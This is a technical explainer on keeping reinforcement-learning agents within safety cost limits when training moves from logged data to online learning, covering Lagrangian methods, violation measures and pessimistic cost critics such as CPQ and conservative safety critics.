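# Keeping to safety constraints when reinforcement learning moves from logged data to online learning

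## Constrained reinforcement learning, logged data and the start of online learning

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from the rewards that follow them. Constrained reinforcement learning adds a second signal, cost, and the agent must earn as much reward as possible while keeping total cost under a limit. A delivery robot might earn reward for distance covered and incur cost for each collision. Engineers keep reward and cost separate because it is usually easier to decide how many collisions are tolerable than how many metres of travel would make up for one.

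An agent can learn online, by acting and observing what follows, or offline, from a log of what earlier controllers did. Online learning involves mistakes, and Ray, Achiam and Amodei, in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a robot working among people should never injure anyone while it explores. They expected training to move out of simulators into the real world, where such errors matter. To reduce these mistakes, an agent can first learn a decent policy from the log and then improve it by acting. The difficulty comes at the handover, which runs from the first online episode until cost settles. During this period, an agent that met its cost limit after offline training may break it, or may stay so far inside it that it stops improving.

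### A ball on a circle

A small simulated task called BallCircle illustrates most of this. It comes from *Bullet-Safety-Gym* (Gronauer, 2022), a free collection of test environments. The agent controls a ball on a flat plane. At each step it receives the state, eight numbers that describe the ball's situation, and chooses an action, a push with two components. The agent earns more reward the faster the ball moves clockwise and the closer it stays to the edge of a circle. It incurs cost when the ball leaves a permitted zone marked off by two boundaries.

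An episode is one run of the task, from reset to reset. Gronauer set episodes of 250 steps and a cost limit of 25. *Towards Fast Safe Online Reinforcement Learning via Policy Finetuning* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2024) uses 200 steps and a limit of 20, which are the figures relevant here. The example output on PyPI's *bullet safety gym* page shows a cost of 1.0 for a single step. At that rate, both versions let the ball spend a tenth of each episode outside the zone.

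The agent's policy, written π, is the rule it uses to pick actions. It gives a probability for each action in each state, and here it is a small neural network. When Gronauer trained an algorithm that ignores cost, the ball incurred 3.19 times the allowed cost. A constrained version of the same algorithm, at the best of several settings, incurred 0.97 of the allowed cost and still earned 96% as much reward.

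### The constrained problem and its multiplier

Researchers formalise such tasks as a constrained Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next, a reward function r, a cost function c, a distribution of starting states and a cost limit d. Most formulations also include a discount factor γ, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks the weight of later steps. With γ = 0.99, the value Chen and colleagues use, a reward a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of an immediate one. The expected reward and cost of a policy are then

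$$R(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big], \qquad C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big],$$

and the problem is

$$\max_\pi R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C(\pi) \le d.$$

The limit applies to the average cost per episode, so a policy with a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 40 in the other half satisfies a limit of 20.

Liu, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add up an episode's costs without discounting before comparing them with the limit. By that count, a ball that spends a steady tenth of its steps outside the zone has an episode cost of 20, but its discounted cost is only about 8.7. Comparing a discounted prediction with a limit of 20 therefore unintentionally relaxes the limit.

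The usual way to solve the problem is to fold cost into the objective with a weight λ, the Lagrange multiplier:

$$\min_{\lambda \ge 0} \max_\pi \; \big[ R(\pi) - \lambda\,(C(\pi) - d) \big].$$

The expression in brackets is the Lagrangian. The multiplier λ sets how much each unit of cost subtracts from the reward. Once λ is fixed, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning with a single combined reward and no separate constraint. Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues (2025) use this approach in *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, replacing each logged reward r with r − λ(c − (1 − γ)d), where (1 − γ)d spreads the limit d evenly over the discounted steps.

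The right price depends on the task, so the algorithm has to find it. Dual ascent does so by trial:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t + \alpha_\lambda\,(C(\pi_t) - d)\big).$$

The multiplier goes up when cost is above the limit and down when cost is below it, at a speed set by the step size α_λ. Chen and colleagues list a step size of 0.0001, so if the ball's episode cost is 80 against a limit of 20, one update adds 0.006 to the multiplier.

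According to Chemingui and colleagues, the min–max problem has the same solution as the original when the agent can mix policies at random and at least one policy has an expected cost strictly below the limit. At the solution, either the multiplier is zero or expected cost equals the limit. On BallCircle, where the ball can earn more reward by incurring more cost, the best policy should therefore have a cost of about 20, and a policy with a cost of 3 is probably earning less reward than it could. These results describe the solution but not the training that leads to it, when dual ascent raises the multiplier only after cost has exceeded the limit and so doesn't ensure that cost stays below it.

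### SAC-Lag: two critics and a price

For online learning, Chen and colleagues use SAC-Lag, which combines the Lagrangian with soft actor-critic (SAC), a widely used method for continuous actions such as forces. *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort* (2020) describes an early use of a closely related method on a physical walking robot, which took more than 12 seconds to reset after each fall. This method trains one function to predict reward and another to predict a safety term, and adjusts a multiplier to balance the two.

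Such predictors are called critics. The reward critic Q(s, a) estimates the discounted reward that follows if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. The cost critic Q_c(s, a) does the same for cost. Both learn from transitions, single recorded steps that hold a state, an action, a reward, a cost and the next state s′. For the cost critic, training moves Q_c(s, a) towards the target

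$$c + \gamma\, Q_c(s', a'),$$

where a′ is an action the current policy would choose in s′. The target contains the critic's own estimate for the next step, so errors can travel backwards from one state to another.

One round of SAC-Lag goes as follows:

1. The agent runs its policy, for three episodes per round in the experiments of Chen and colleagues, and stores the transitions in a replay buffer, a memory that there holds up to a million of them.
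2. The algorithm draws a random batch from the buffer and moves both critics towards their targets.
3. It changes the policy so as to lower the loss below.
4. It updates the multiplier by dual ascent.

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, \alpha \log \pi(a|s) - \big(Q(s,a) - \lambda\, Q_c(s,a)\big) \big]$$

The first term, which has a small weight α, keeps the policy somewhat random so that the agent continues to explore. The rest favours actions with a high score, calculated as predicted reward minus the multiplier λ times predicted cost. Suppose the ball can push outwards, with predicted reward 60 and predicted cost 9, or inwards, with predicted reward 55 and predicted cost 2. At λ = 0.5, the outward push scores 55.5 and the inward push 54, so the policy shifts outwards. At λ = 1, the scores are 51 and 53, so it shifts inwards. This step doesn't use the true cost, so errors in the cost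 critic or the multiplier directly affect the agent's behaviour.

Implementations differ in which cost estimate they use to update the multiplier. In *Safe Policy Exploration Improvement via Subgoals* (2024), the multiplier falls when the cost critic's prediction is under the limit and rises otherwise. Chen and colleagues use the measured cost of new episodes, as does Liu and colleagues' software library. Measured cost looks safer at the switch to online learning, since a critic that underestimates cost would otherwise lower the multiplier too. Neither version guarantees safety. *Safe Planning and Policy Optimization via World Model Learning* (2025) reports that SAC-Lag learns from fewer samples than some earlier constrained methods, but has biased value estimates and no formal assurance of safety.

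### What a fixed log can teach

Offline learning lacks the first of those four steps, since the algorithm has only a log. The BallCircle log that Liu and colleagues published holds 886 episodes and at most 177,200 transitions, and the highest total cost of any episode is 80. They made it by training several algorithms under many different cost limits and then thinning out near-duplicates, so that it includes both cautious and reckless behavior, a variety few real logs will have.

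An algorithm can imitate the behaviour in such data, or fit critics and favour the better recorded actions. Liu and colleagues tested seven offline methods, averaging results over three cost limits. On BallCircle, imitating the whole log produced 4.71 times the permitted cost. Imitating only the episodes that met the limit reduced this to 0.65, but reward fell from 0.74 to 0.52, where 1 is the highest recorded return for the task. The only other method to finish under the limit was CPQ, which trains its cost critic to overestimate the cost of unfamiliar actions. It incurred 0.76 of the permitted cost and earned a reward of 0.64.

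Logged data do not show what would have happened after actions nobody took. An out-of-distribution action is one unlike those the data contain for similar states, such as a hard outward push at full speed near the boundary when every logged controller eased off there. The cost critic, a neural network, still produces an estimate for that push, but no data constrain it. The estimate then enters the training targets of earlier states. The policy update also searches for actions with high predicted reward and low predicted cost, so it tends to pick actions whose cost the critic has underestimated. In offline training the error goes uncorrected, because the agent cannot try the push, incur the cost and store the result in its buffer as an online agent would.

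This problem is more serious with a cost limit than with reward alone. Liu and colleagues observe that small biases rarely do much harm in ordinary offline learning, but under a cost limit, underestimating cost leads to risky policies and overestimating it leads to overly cautious ones. Dual ascent also needs the current policy's cost to update the Lagrange multiplier, and this has to be estimated from the log because the policy may not be run offline. These estimates are unstable, and Chemingui and colleagues report that Lagrangian methods trained this way often oscillate or end up with policies that earn almost no reward.

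A common way to avoid out-of-distribution actions is to keep the new policy close to the one that produced the data. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Koirala, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) writes this as a second constraint, a cap on a statistical distance between the two policies. A tight cap makes the agent give up reward it could have earned safely, while a loose one allows out-of-distribution actions again. The logged data alone is not enough to determine where the cap should be.

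### Why continue online

The first reason to keep learning after training on the log is that the log doesn't cover every action and situation, and the agent can learn about the missing ones only from new experience. The second is that conditions change, as when a robot's motors wear or the floor gets wet. Liu and colleagues list safe adaptation to new environments from a few samples among the field's open problems.

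Offline training can also leave reward unearned. In the main BallCircle experiment of Chen and colleagues, the offline policy earned a reward of 166 at a cost of 11. After 500 rounds of online learning with their method, the agent earned 603.9 at a cost of 19.8. A better offline algorithm would have closed much of that gap, since a larger offline model, the constrained decision transformer, earned 521.7 at a cost of 18.3 before any online learning. The case for online learning is therefore stronger when the logged data are poor than when the first algorithm used them badly.

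The alternative, starting online learning from scratch, also has a drawback. In the same experiment, SAC-Lag with randomly initialized networks still had an episode cost of 88.9 after 100 rounds, or about 300 episodes. This makes a warm start appealing, in which online learning begins from the policy and critics obtained offline.

### The test suites

Nearly all the evidence on warm starts comes from simulators, and the same few names recur.

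- **Safety Gymnasium** succeeds Safety Gym, the suite that Ray and colleagues introduced. *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023) divides its tasks into navigation, where a robot must reach goals or push objects while avoiding hazards, and velocity, where a running or swimming robot must keep to a speed limit.
- **Bullet Safety Gym** is Gronauer's collection, the home of BallCircle. It has four agents (ball, car, drone and a four-legged "ant") and four tasks, and its episodes are mostly shorter. Gronauer designed its tests to judge safety at the end of training and disregarded violations before that.
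- **DSRL** is the set of logs from Liu and colleagues: more than 75,000 episodes across 38 tasks, 21 of them from Safety Gymnasium, eight from Bullet Safety Gym and nine from the driving simulator MetaDrive.

Results from one suite do not always hold on another. Liu and colleagues found that many methods that stay within the limit on Bullet Safety Gym's circle tasks exceed it on almost identical tasks in Safety Gymnasium. They attribute this to Safety Gymnasium's longer episodes and finer time steps.

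### Two ways the handover fails

One failure is a violation spike, a temporary rise of episode cost above the limit. Chen and colleagues gave SAC-Lag a plain warm start on HalfCheetah, a running robot with a speed constraint and a cost limit of 20. The offline policy had an episode cost of 17. After 800 rounds of online learning the cost was 180.5, and by round 4,000 it had fallen to 15.4.

The other failure is stagnation at a cost far below the limit. On BallCircle, the offline policy earned a reward of 166 at a cost of 11. After 100 rounds of online learning from that warm start, the ball had stopped leaving the zone, which brought the cost to 0.0, but the reward had fallen to 54.7. After 500 rounds the reward was 176.6, only slightly more than at the start. When Chen and colleagues repeated the plain warm start on BallCircle with a different offline algorithm, BEAR-Lag, the cost rose from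 19 to 101.9 within 100 rounds and was still 100 after 500 rounds.

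## What counts as keeping to the limit while learning

Chen and colleagues trained a HalfCheetah agent whose cost was under its limit before online learning and at the end of it, but spiked to about nine times the limit in between. Someone who reported only the first and last costs could truthfully write that the agent satisfied the constraint. Researchers use "satisfies the constraint" for at least six different claims, not all of which rule out such a spike.

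### Six claims under one name

Suppose online learning lasts K episodes. Let D_k be the cost the agent actually incurs in episode k, added up without discounting. Let J_k be the expected value of D_k, which is the average cost the agent would incur if it could replay that episode many times with the same policy. With a limit d, the claims are:

1. The final policy's expected cost is within the limit: J_K ≤ d.
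2. The average cost over training is within the limit: (D_1 + … + D_K)/K ≤ d.
3. Every intermediate policy's expected cost is within the limit: J_k ≤ d for every k.
4. Every episode's cost is within the limit: D_k ≤ d for every k.
5. The agent never enters an unsafe state.
6. Excess cost, the sum of max(0, D_k − d) over all episodes, stays below some stated bound B.

The usual constrained problem applies the limit only to the policy that training is meant to find, not to the policies the agent uses along the way. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, therefore restated the problem so that every policy up to the current one must respect the limit. *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) covers stricter problems, in which the constraint must hold with probability one even during training, whether it applies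 to total cost, a set of unsafe states or the cost of each step.

Few online methods guarantee safety during training. In *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) classify algorithms by whether their safety guarantee covers training or only the final policy. They list more than a dozen online methods for a limit on expected total cost, and credit only one, DOPE, with a guarantee during training. They also count offline algorithms as safe during training, because these never act in the environment, but that reason no longer applies once an agent starts learning online.

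### Which claims imply which

In many tasks, an agent incurs cost only in unsafe states, for instance one unit for each step inside a hazard. An agent that is guaranteed never to enter such a state has zero cost in every episode, and the other five claims follow.

A guarantee on every episode is the next strongest. If no episode can cost more than 20, then neither a policy's expected cost nor the average cost over training can exceed 20, and excess cost is zero. A guarantee on every policy is weaker, because single episodes may still exceed the limit, but it covers the final policy and keeps the expected average cost over training within the limit. Guarantees on the final policy and on the average over training do not imply each other.

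Checking a policy's expected cost can give a very different result from checking the cost of each episode. The earlier example policy, which has a cost of 0 in half its episodes and 40 in the rest, never breaks a limit of 20 on expected cost. But over 100 episodes, about 50 exceed the limit by 20 each, for a total excess cost of about 1,000.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) gives a simple example. An agent can repeatedly go left, which brings one unit of reward and one of damage each time, or go right, which ends the episode. If damage must never exceed 5, the best policy is to go left five times and then right. When the limit of 5 applies only to average damage per episode, the best policy goes left with probability 5/6 at each step. Both policies earn an average reward of 5, but the second exceeds 5 units of damage in about a third of its episodes and reaches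 20 or more in roughly one in forty.

A record of past episodes is also weaker than a guarantee. A policy whose expected cost of 25 is over the limit may happen to incur a cost of 18, which is within it, in the one episode the agent runs with that policy. So even if every episode in a run stays within the limit, some of the policies used may have had expected costs above it.

If the total excess cost over K episodes is at most B, the average cost per episode is at most d + B/K, where d is the limit. With a limit of 20 and a bound of 800, the average can be as high as 28 over 100 episodes, but no higher than 20.08 over 10,000. The bound does not guarantee that the final policy keeps to the limit, because the excess may occur in the last few episodes. But if the same bound holds however long the agent runs, the excess per episode has to shrink towards zero.

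Some engineers would rather limit the probability of ever entering an unsafe state during an episode. Wachi and colleagues repeat a standard argument that this probability is never greater than the expected number of unsafe steps. Limiting the expected number to 0.01 therefore keeps the probability at or below 1% per episode, but a limit of 20 does not restrict the probability at all, because no probability exceeds 1. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a suitable cost can imply the probabilistic constraint, though the two are not equivalent. For example, an agent that enters a hazard in 1% of its episodes and stays there for 100 steps each time meets the 1% limit, but its expected number of unsafe steps is 1, a hundred times the limit of 0.01. The risk also accumulates during learning, so an agent with a 1% chance of entering an unsafe state in each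 episode has a 63% chance of doing so at least once in 100 independent episodes.

### Two runs with the same average, and a third

This example assumes a limit of 20 and a run of 100 online episodes. It also assumes that all episodes under the same policy have the same cost, so expected and actual cost are equal.

| Run | Episode costs | Final cost | Average cost | Excess cost | Peak cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
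| A | 19 in every episode | 19 | 19 | 0 | 19 |
| B | 100 in the first ten, 10 in the other ninety | 10 | 19 | 800 | 100 |
| C | 28 in every episode | 28 | 28 | 800 | 28 |

Run B resembles a violation spike at the handover. Its final policy has a lower cost than run A's, and its average cost is the same. Only the last two columns show that it spent ten episodes at five times the limit, exceeding it by 80 in each.

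Excess cost is not enough by itself. Run C has the same excess cost as run B, but it is spread thinly over the whole of training, and the run never comes within the limit. Peak cost, the highest cost of any single episode, distinguishes the two runs. However, peak cost depends on one episode and cannot fall as a run gets longer. Excess cost also doesn't measure how far an agent stays below the limit, so an agent with a cost of 1 per episode scores the same zero as run A.

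Stooke and colleagues report a close relative of excess cost. For each successive policy they take the amount by which its expected cost exceeds the limit, and they add these amounts up over training:

$$C_{\text{FOM}} = \sum_k \max\big(0,\; J_k - d\big).$$

They estimate J_k from the episodes the agent runs while learning. When one policy runs several episodes, this means averaging first and subtracting the limit afterwards, which lowers the figure. If the three episodes in one of Chen and colleagues' rounds cost 0, 0 and 60, their average is 20 and the policy has no excess, while the episode-by-episode count is 40. The same ordering holds in general:

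$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, D_k - d)\big] \;\ge\; \max\big(0,\; \mathbb{E}[D_k] - d\big).$$

Two papers can therefore publish different excess figures for identical behaviour, and a reader needs to know which calculation each used.

### The cost rate

Ray and colleagues proposed a simpler measure in 2019. The cost rate, ρ_c, is the sum of all costs during training divided by the number of steps the agent took. Multiplied by the average episode length, it gives the average cost per episode, so the agent kept to the limit on average if

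$$\rho_c \, T_{\text{ep}} \le d.$$

If runs A and B use 200-step episodes, as in Chen and colleagues' version of BallCircle, each has a total cost of 1,900 over 20,000 steps. That is an average of 0.095 per step, or 19 per episode.

The proposal improved on existing practice, in which some researchers compared cost curves by eye and preferred those with fewer or smaller spikes, while others counted entries into undesired states. Ray and colleagues wanted a number that covers all of the agent's actual experience. Separate test episodes can be misleading because an agent that acts partly at random while it learns may be tested with the randomness switched off.

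The choice of measure can change which algorithm ranks higher. Ray and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian on 18 Safety Gym tasks and scaled the results so that unconstrained PPO scores 1. TRPO-Lagrangian had the smaller violation at the end of training (0.018 against 0.026) but the higher cost rate over the whole of training (0.265 against 0.245). With three random seeds per task, differences this small may well be noise, but final violation and cost over training are clearly separate measures.

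Ray and colleagues acknowledge two flaws in the cost rate. First, a much longer run can "average away" bad behaviour early in training. In run B, the average since the start is 100 after ten episodes and 28 after fifty, and reaches 20 only at episode 90. If the agent kept incurring a cost of 10 per episode until episode 1,000, the average would fall to 10.9, but the excess cost would still be 800. Second, a run whose cost swings widely can have the same rate as a steady one. Their rule for ranking agents has both flaws. If two agents end within the limit after equal training and have equal cost rates, the one with the higher final reward ranks higher, so a slightly better reward would put run B ahead of run A.

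They considered counting only cost above the limit but rejected this, arguing that equal sums of cost usually mean equal risk, so a measure should include all of it. This is in tension with their case for using constraints, that safety requirements generally have a saturation point below which less cost no longer makes a system meaningfully safer. If that is right, run B gains little safety from having ninety episodes at 10 instead of 19, yet in the cost rate those episodes fully offset its ten episodes at 100. Their argument for the cost rate holds best where each unit of cost does the same harm whenever it occurs.

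### Violations that cancel and violations that do not

The same problem runs through the theory of online learning, where the usual yardstick is regret, the total amount by which an agent falls short over K episodes. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, distinguish two kinds of regret for constraints. For a single constraint they are

$$\text{signed: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} (J_k - d), \qquad \text{positive part: } \sum_{k=1}^{K} \max(0,\; J_k - d).$$

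In the signed sum, an episode below the limit offsets one above it. Run B exceeds the limit by a total of 800 in its first ten episodes and stays below it by a total of 900 in the rest, so its signed sum is −100. Run A has the same signed sum. The positive-part sum, which counts only the amounts above the limit, is 800 for Run B and 0 for Run A.

Theorists try to prove that such a sum grows more slowly than the number of episodes. If it grows like √K, a hundred times as many episodes produce only ten times the total, and the average violation per episode tends to zero. When this holds for the positive-part sum, violations must become rarer or smaller. The signed sum can grow this slowly without any such improvement, because episodes below the limit cancel violations. With a limit of 20, an agent whose policies have costs of 40 and 0 in alternate episodes breaks the limit every second episode,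 yet its signed sum never exceeds 20. A bound on the positive-part sum also bounds the signed sum, but the reverse does not hold.

Efroni and colleagues analysed four algorithms for problems with finitely many states and actions. For the two that solve a linear program before each episode, they proved a √K bound on the positive-part sum. For the two Lagrangian ones, which are related to SAC-Lag, they could bound only the signed sum. This weaker bound holds at every stopping point up to K, which gives some protection against an early spike, because the agent has no earlier caution to offset it. Run B's signed sum, for example, is 800 after ten episodes. The protection is weaker later, when a long cautious stretch can offset a burst of violations.

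They left open whether a Lagrangian method could achieve the stronger bound. *Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2023) traces the difficulty to the algorithms themselves, not just the proofs, because their oscillation keeps individual policies from settling near the limit. Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024) showed this in simulation in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*. They generated a random problem with five states, five actions and five steps per episode, in which reward and safety conflicted. The standard Lagrangian method kept oscillating across the limit and went on violating it indefinitely. It did better than their own method, which damps the oscillations, by the signed measure but worse by the positive-part measure. Changing the learning rate made the oscillations faster or slower but no smaller.

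For the damped method, Müller and colleagues proved that the positive-part sum grows no faster than about K^0.93, so the share of episodes with a violation above any fixed size must eventually approach zero. Halving the guaranteed upper limit on that share takes more than 16,000 times as many episodes, compared with four times as many under a √K bound. The result therefore guarantees almost nothing about the first few hundred episodes of a handover. The method did better in their simulations than the theory guarantees, so the bound is probably loose.

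Later bounds are much tighter. Zuo, Wang and He (2026), in *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs*, tighten the limit by a margin that starts large and shrinks as the agent learns. They prove that the positive-part sum stays nearly constant however long learning continues, but the reward shortfall may grow like K^(5/6). This bound comes closest to the claim of bounded excess cost. Yu, Wei and Lee (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs*, prove a √K bound on the positive-part sum even when rewards and constraints change arbitrarily between episodes.

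These results are easy to misread because papers use different names for the same measure and similar names for different ones. Zuo and colleagues call the positive-part sum "strong" violation, and Yu and colleagues call it "hard" violation. *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) calls it "positive cumulative" violation and gives the reason for using it: an agent should not be able to make up for large early violations by playing very safely afterwards. Plain "constraint violation" often means the signed kind. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* (2026) uses a definition that looks like the strong one, but it adds up all the episodes before replacing a negative total with zero, so run B has no violation under that definition.

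Even the strong version is based on each policy's expected cost. The policy whose cost is 0 or 40 with equal chance has an expected cost of 20, so its strong violation is zero in every episode, including those where its cost is 40.

### Matching the measure to the harm

Chen and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must reach its destination without exceeding a fuel limit. If the limit is a monthly fuel budget, a litre saved on one trip makes up for a litre wasted on another, and average cost is the right measure. Runs A and B burn the same amount. But if the limit is the size of the tank, a vehicle that needs 100 units of fuel but carries only 20 will run out on the way. Saving fuel on later trips can't make up for that, so the limit has to hold on every trip.

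Müller and colleagues remark that once a vehicle has hit a wall, driving overly safely in the next episode doesn't help. That counts against the signed sum, but excess cost has a problem too. If each unit of cost were one collision, excess cost above a limit of 20 would ignore the first twenty collisions in every episode, and run A would have 1,900 collisions and an excess cost of zero. When every collision does the same damage, the total count matters, and it can be calculated from Ray and colleagues' cost rate if the number of steps is known. When a robot can take twenty light bumps between inspections but not a hundred, the limit marks a real threshold, and excess cost is the better guide.

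For collisions that injure people, the sensible limit is zero, and at that limit the measures mostly agree. No episode can fall below the limit to offset one that exceeds it, and excess cost equals total cost. The average cost can be zero only if every episode's cost is zero. The measures disagree mainly because engineers set limits above zero when they are willing to tolerate some of the harm.

Zuo and colleagues give two examples of harm that does not average out. In power grids, repeated violations build up mechanical or thermal stress, which excess cost measures well. In automated anaesthesia, a few severe breaches can cause irreversible injury. They use strong violation for both, but it seems the wrong choice for anaesthesia unless peak cost is reported too. A patient might tolerate many small breaches but not one large one, and strong violation gives runs B and C the same total of 800.

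An episode's total cost may not show when harm occurred or how severe it was. Twenty consecutive unsafe steps add up to the same cost as twenty scattered over the episode, and in Ray and colleagues' experiments any unsafe interaction has a cost of 1, whether it is a light touch or a hard crash. Wachi and colleagues note that some researchers therefore impose a limit on every step for planetary exploration and medical treatment. They add that constraints which must hold with certainty usually reduce the reward an agent can earn. Stagnation at the handover is the extreme case. The warm-started ball that stopped leaving its zone was within the limit by any of these standards but had lost about two thirds of its reward. A cost figure for the handover is therefore hard to interpret without the reward earned over the same episodes.

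## Learning a pessimistic cost estimate from logged data

The policy update tends to pick actions whose cost the critic has underestimated, so offline algorithms are usually pessimistic, assuming the worse outcome where there is little data.

A pessimistic estimate is low for reward but high for cost. Suppose that, given the log, an unfamiliar push could have a reward anywhere from 40 to 60 and a cost anywhere from 5 to 35. At λ = 1, the pessimistic score is 40 − 35 = 5, while the optimistic one is 60 − 5 = 55. Many algorithms train two reward critics and use the lower prediction, which makes the reward estimate more pessimistic. Xu, Zhan and Zhu (2021), in *Constraints Penalized Q-learning for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave this step out of their cost critic because it would tend to underestimate cost.

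Cost estimates can also be too pessimistic. If a cost critic overestimates every action by 10, it may put all of them over the limit, whereas a reward critic that underestimates every action by 10 still ranks them correctly.

### Constraints Penalized Q-learning

Xu and colleagues point out that a cap on the distance between the new policy and the data can conflict with the cost limit. If half the data comes from an unsafe controller, a policy that matches the data will be unsafe too. Deleting that half fixes this but also removes the transitions with the highest reward. Their method, Constraints Penalized Q-learning (CPQ), drops the cap and treats actions unlike those in the data as unsafe.

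To recognise such actions, CPQ first trains a conditional variational autoencoder, which is a pair of neural networks. The encoder turns a logged action into a short random code, and the decoder rebuilds the action from the code and the state. Training keeps the codes of logged actions close to a standard normal distribution. For each logged state, CPQ then draws several actions from the current policy and encodes them. It flags an action as out-of-distribution if the action's code lies further from the normal distribution than a chosen threshold.

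The next step raises the predicted cost of the flagged actions. If ν is their distribution and y = c + γQ_c(s′, a′) is the usual target, the cost critic's loss is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{log}}\big[(Q_c(s,a) - y)^2\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{s \sim \text{log},\, a \sim \nu}\big[Q_c(s,a)\big].$$

The first term pulls predictions for logged actions towards their targets. The second lowers the loss when flagged actions have high predicted cost. In practice, CPQ adjusts the weight β automatically and stops increasing it once the average prediction for flagged actions exceeds 1.5 times the cost limit (30 for a limit of 20).

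If the critic were a table with one entry per state and action, the loss would have its minimum at

$$Q_c(s,a) = y + \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{\nu(a|s)}{\pi_{\text{log}}(a|s)},$$

where π_log(a|s) is the frequency of the action in the log. An action gets a larger addition the rarer it is in the log. Xu and colleagues use this to prove that a large enough β lifts every out-of-distribution action above the limit, but they assume that each such action occurs in the log at least occasionally. For an action that never occurs, the denominator is zero and no squared term holds the estimate in place. What a neural network predicts there depends on how it generalises from neighbouring actions. The proof therefore covers rare actions, but not the absent ones that make pessimism necessary in the first place.

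CPQ then uses the cost critic as a gate on reward. The reward critic's target becomes

$$r + \gamma\, \mathbf{1}\big[Q_c(s',a') \le d\big]\, Q(s',a'),$$

where the indicator **1** is 1 if the predicted cost is within the limit d and 0 otherwise. Reward that lies beyond a forbidden action counts as zero. The policy update applies the same gate and maximises what is left. Zero is a pessimistic value here only because Xu and colleagues assume that rewards are never negative. In a task that charges the agent 1 for every step, zero would be the best value available, and the gate would make forbidden actions look attractive.

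This update has no Lagrange multiplier. Xu and colleagues first tried using the same cost critic in the usual objective, Q − λQ_c, but it did not work well. They call the critic "distorted" because the raised values spread to familiar actions near the edge of the data. A yes-or-no gate can still work with some distortion, since it rejects a forbidden action whether the predicted cost is 30 or 300. SAC-Lag multiplies the predicted cost by λ, so any error in the prediction carries over into its objective.

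The experiments used three simulated robots (Hopper, HalfCheetah and Walker2d), with motor torque as the cost and a limit of 30. Each log held two million transitions, half from a policy that met the limit and half from one that violated it. CPQ kept within the limit and earned more reward than two Lagrangian methods that also stayed close to the data. Its cost was sometimes well below the limit, which Xu and colleagues attribute to the detector flagging familiar actions by mistake. The logs were also unusually helpful because they included so much data from a policy that broke the limit.

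### Conservative Safety Critics

Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, use a similar kind of pessimism for an agent that learns online from the start. Their cost is 1 for a catastrophic failure, such as a robot falling over, and 0 otherwise. A failure ends the episode, so expected total cost is the probability of failure, and the limit d is a small probability such as 0.03. The loss is

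$$\beta\Big(-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim D,\,a\sim\pi}[Q_c(s,a)] + \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim D}[Q_c(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_D\big[(Q_c(s,a)-y)^2\big],$$

where D is the replay buffer, which may include logged data. The method borrows from conservative Q-learning, an offline method that lowers the predicted reward of actions the policy would choose and raises that of recorded ones. For cost, Bharadhwaj and colleagues reverse the signs.

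This loss needs no detector for unfamiliar actions. Xu and colleagues argue against such a design on the grounds that raising the cost of everything the policy proposes does harm when the proposals are familiar. The second term partly meets the objection, because the two terms cancel for an action that the policy proposes exactly as often as it appears in the buffer. But the same term has a side effect. For a table, the minimum is at

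$$Q_c(s,a) = y + \beta\left(\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_D(a|s)} - 1\right),$$

where π_D is the frequency in the buffer, and the addition is negative for any action the policy proposes less often than that. Suppose the buffer contains two actions equally often, and the policy now chooses the first 90% of the time. With β = 0.5, the value Bharadhwaj and colleagues used, the first action's estimate moves 0.4 above its target and the second's 0.4 below. Averaged over the policy's choices, the estimate is still 0.32 too high. The critic is therefore pessimistic about the policy as a whole but can be optimistic about a particular action.

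That matters because the method also uses the critic to screen actions one at a time. Before each step, the agent draws an action from its policy and executes it only if Q_c(s, a) ≤ ε, where

$$\varepsilon = (1-\gamma)\big(d - \hat F\big)$$

and F̂ is the share of episodes that ended in failure in the previous round. Otherwise it draws again. With γ = 0.99, a limit of 0.03 and a recent failure rate of 0.01, the threshold is 0.0002. If recent failures exceed the limit, the threshold is negative, so no predicted probability can pass. The agent therefore stops after 100 draws and, if none has passed, takes the one with the lowest predicted cost.

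Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove a bound on the failure probability F of each new policy during training:

$$F_{\text{new}} \;\le\; d + \zeta + \frac{\gamma\,\epsilon_C\sqrt{2\delta}}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{\Delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

It holds with high probability under four assumptions:

- Every action the agent executes has passed the threshold.
- The number of recent episodes is large enough to keep ζ, the error in the measured failure rate, small.
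- Each update changes the policy by no more than δ, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.
- The critic overestimates how much worse than average the policy's actions are, and Δ is the mean size of this overestimate.

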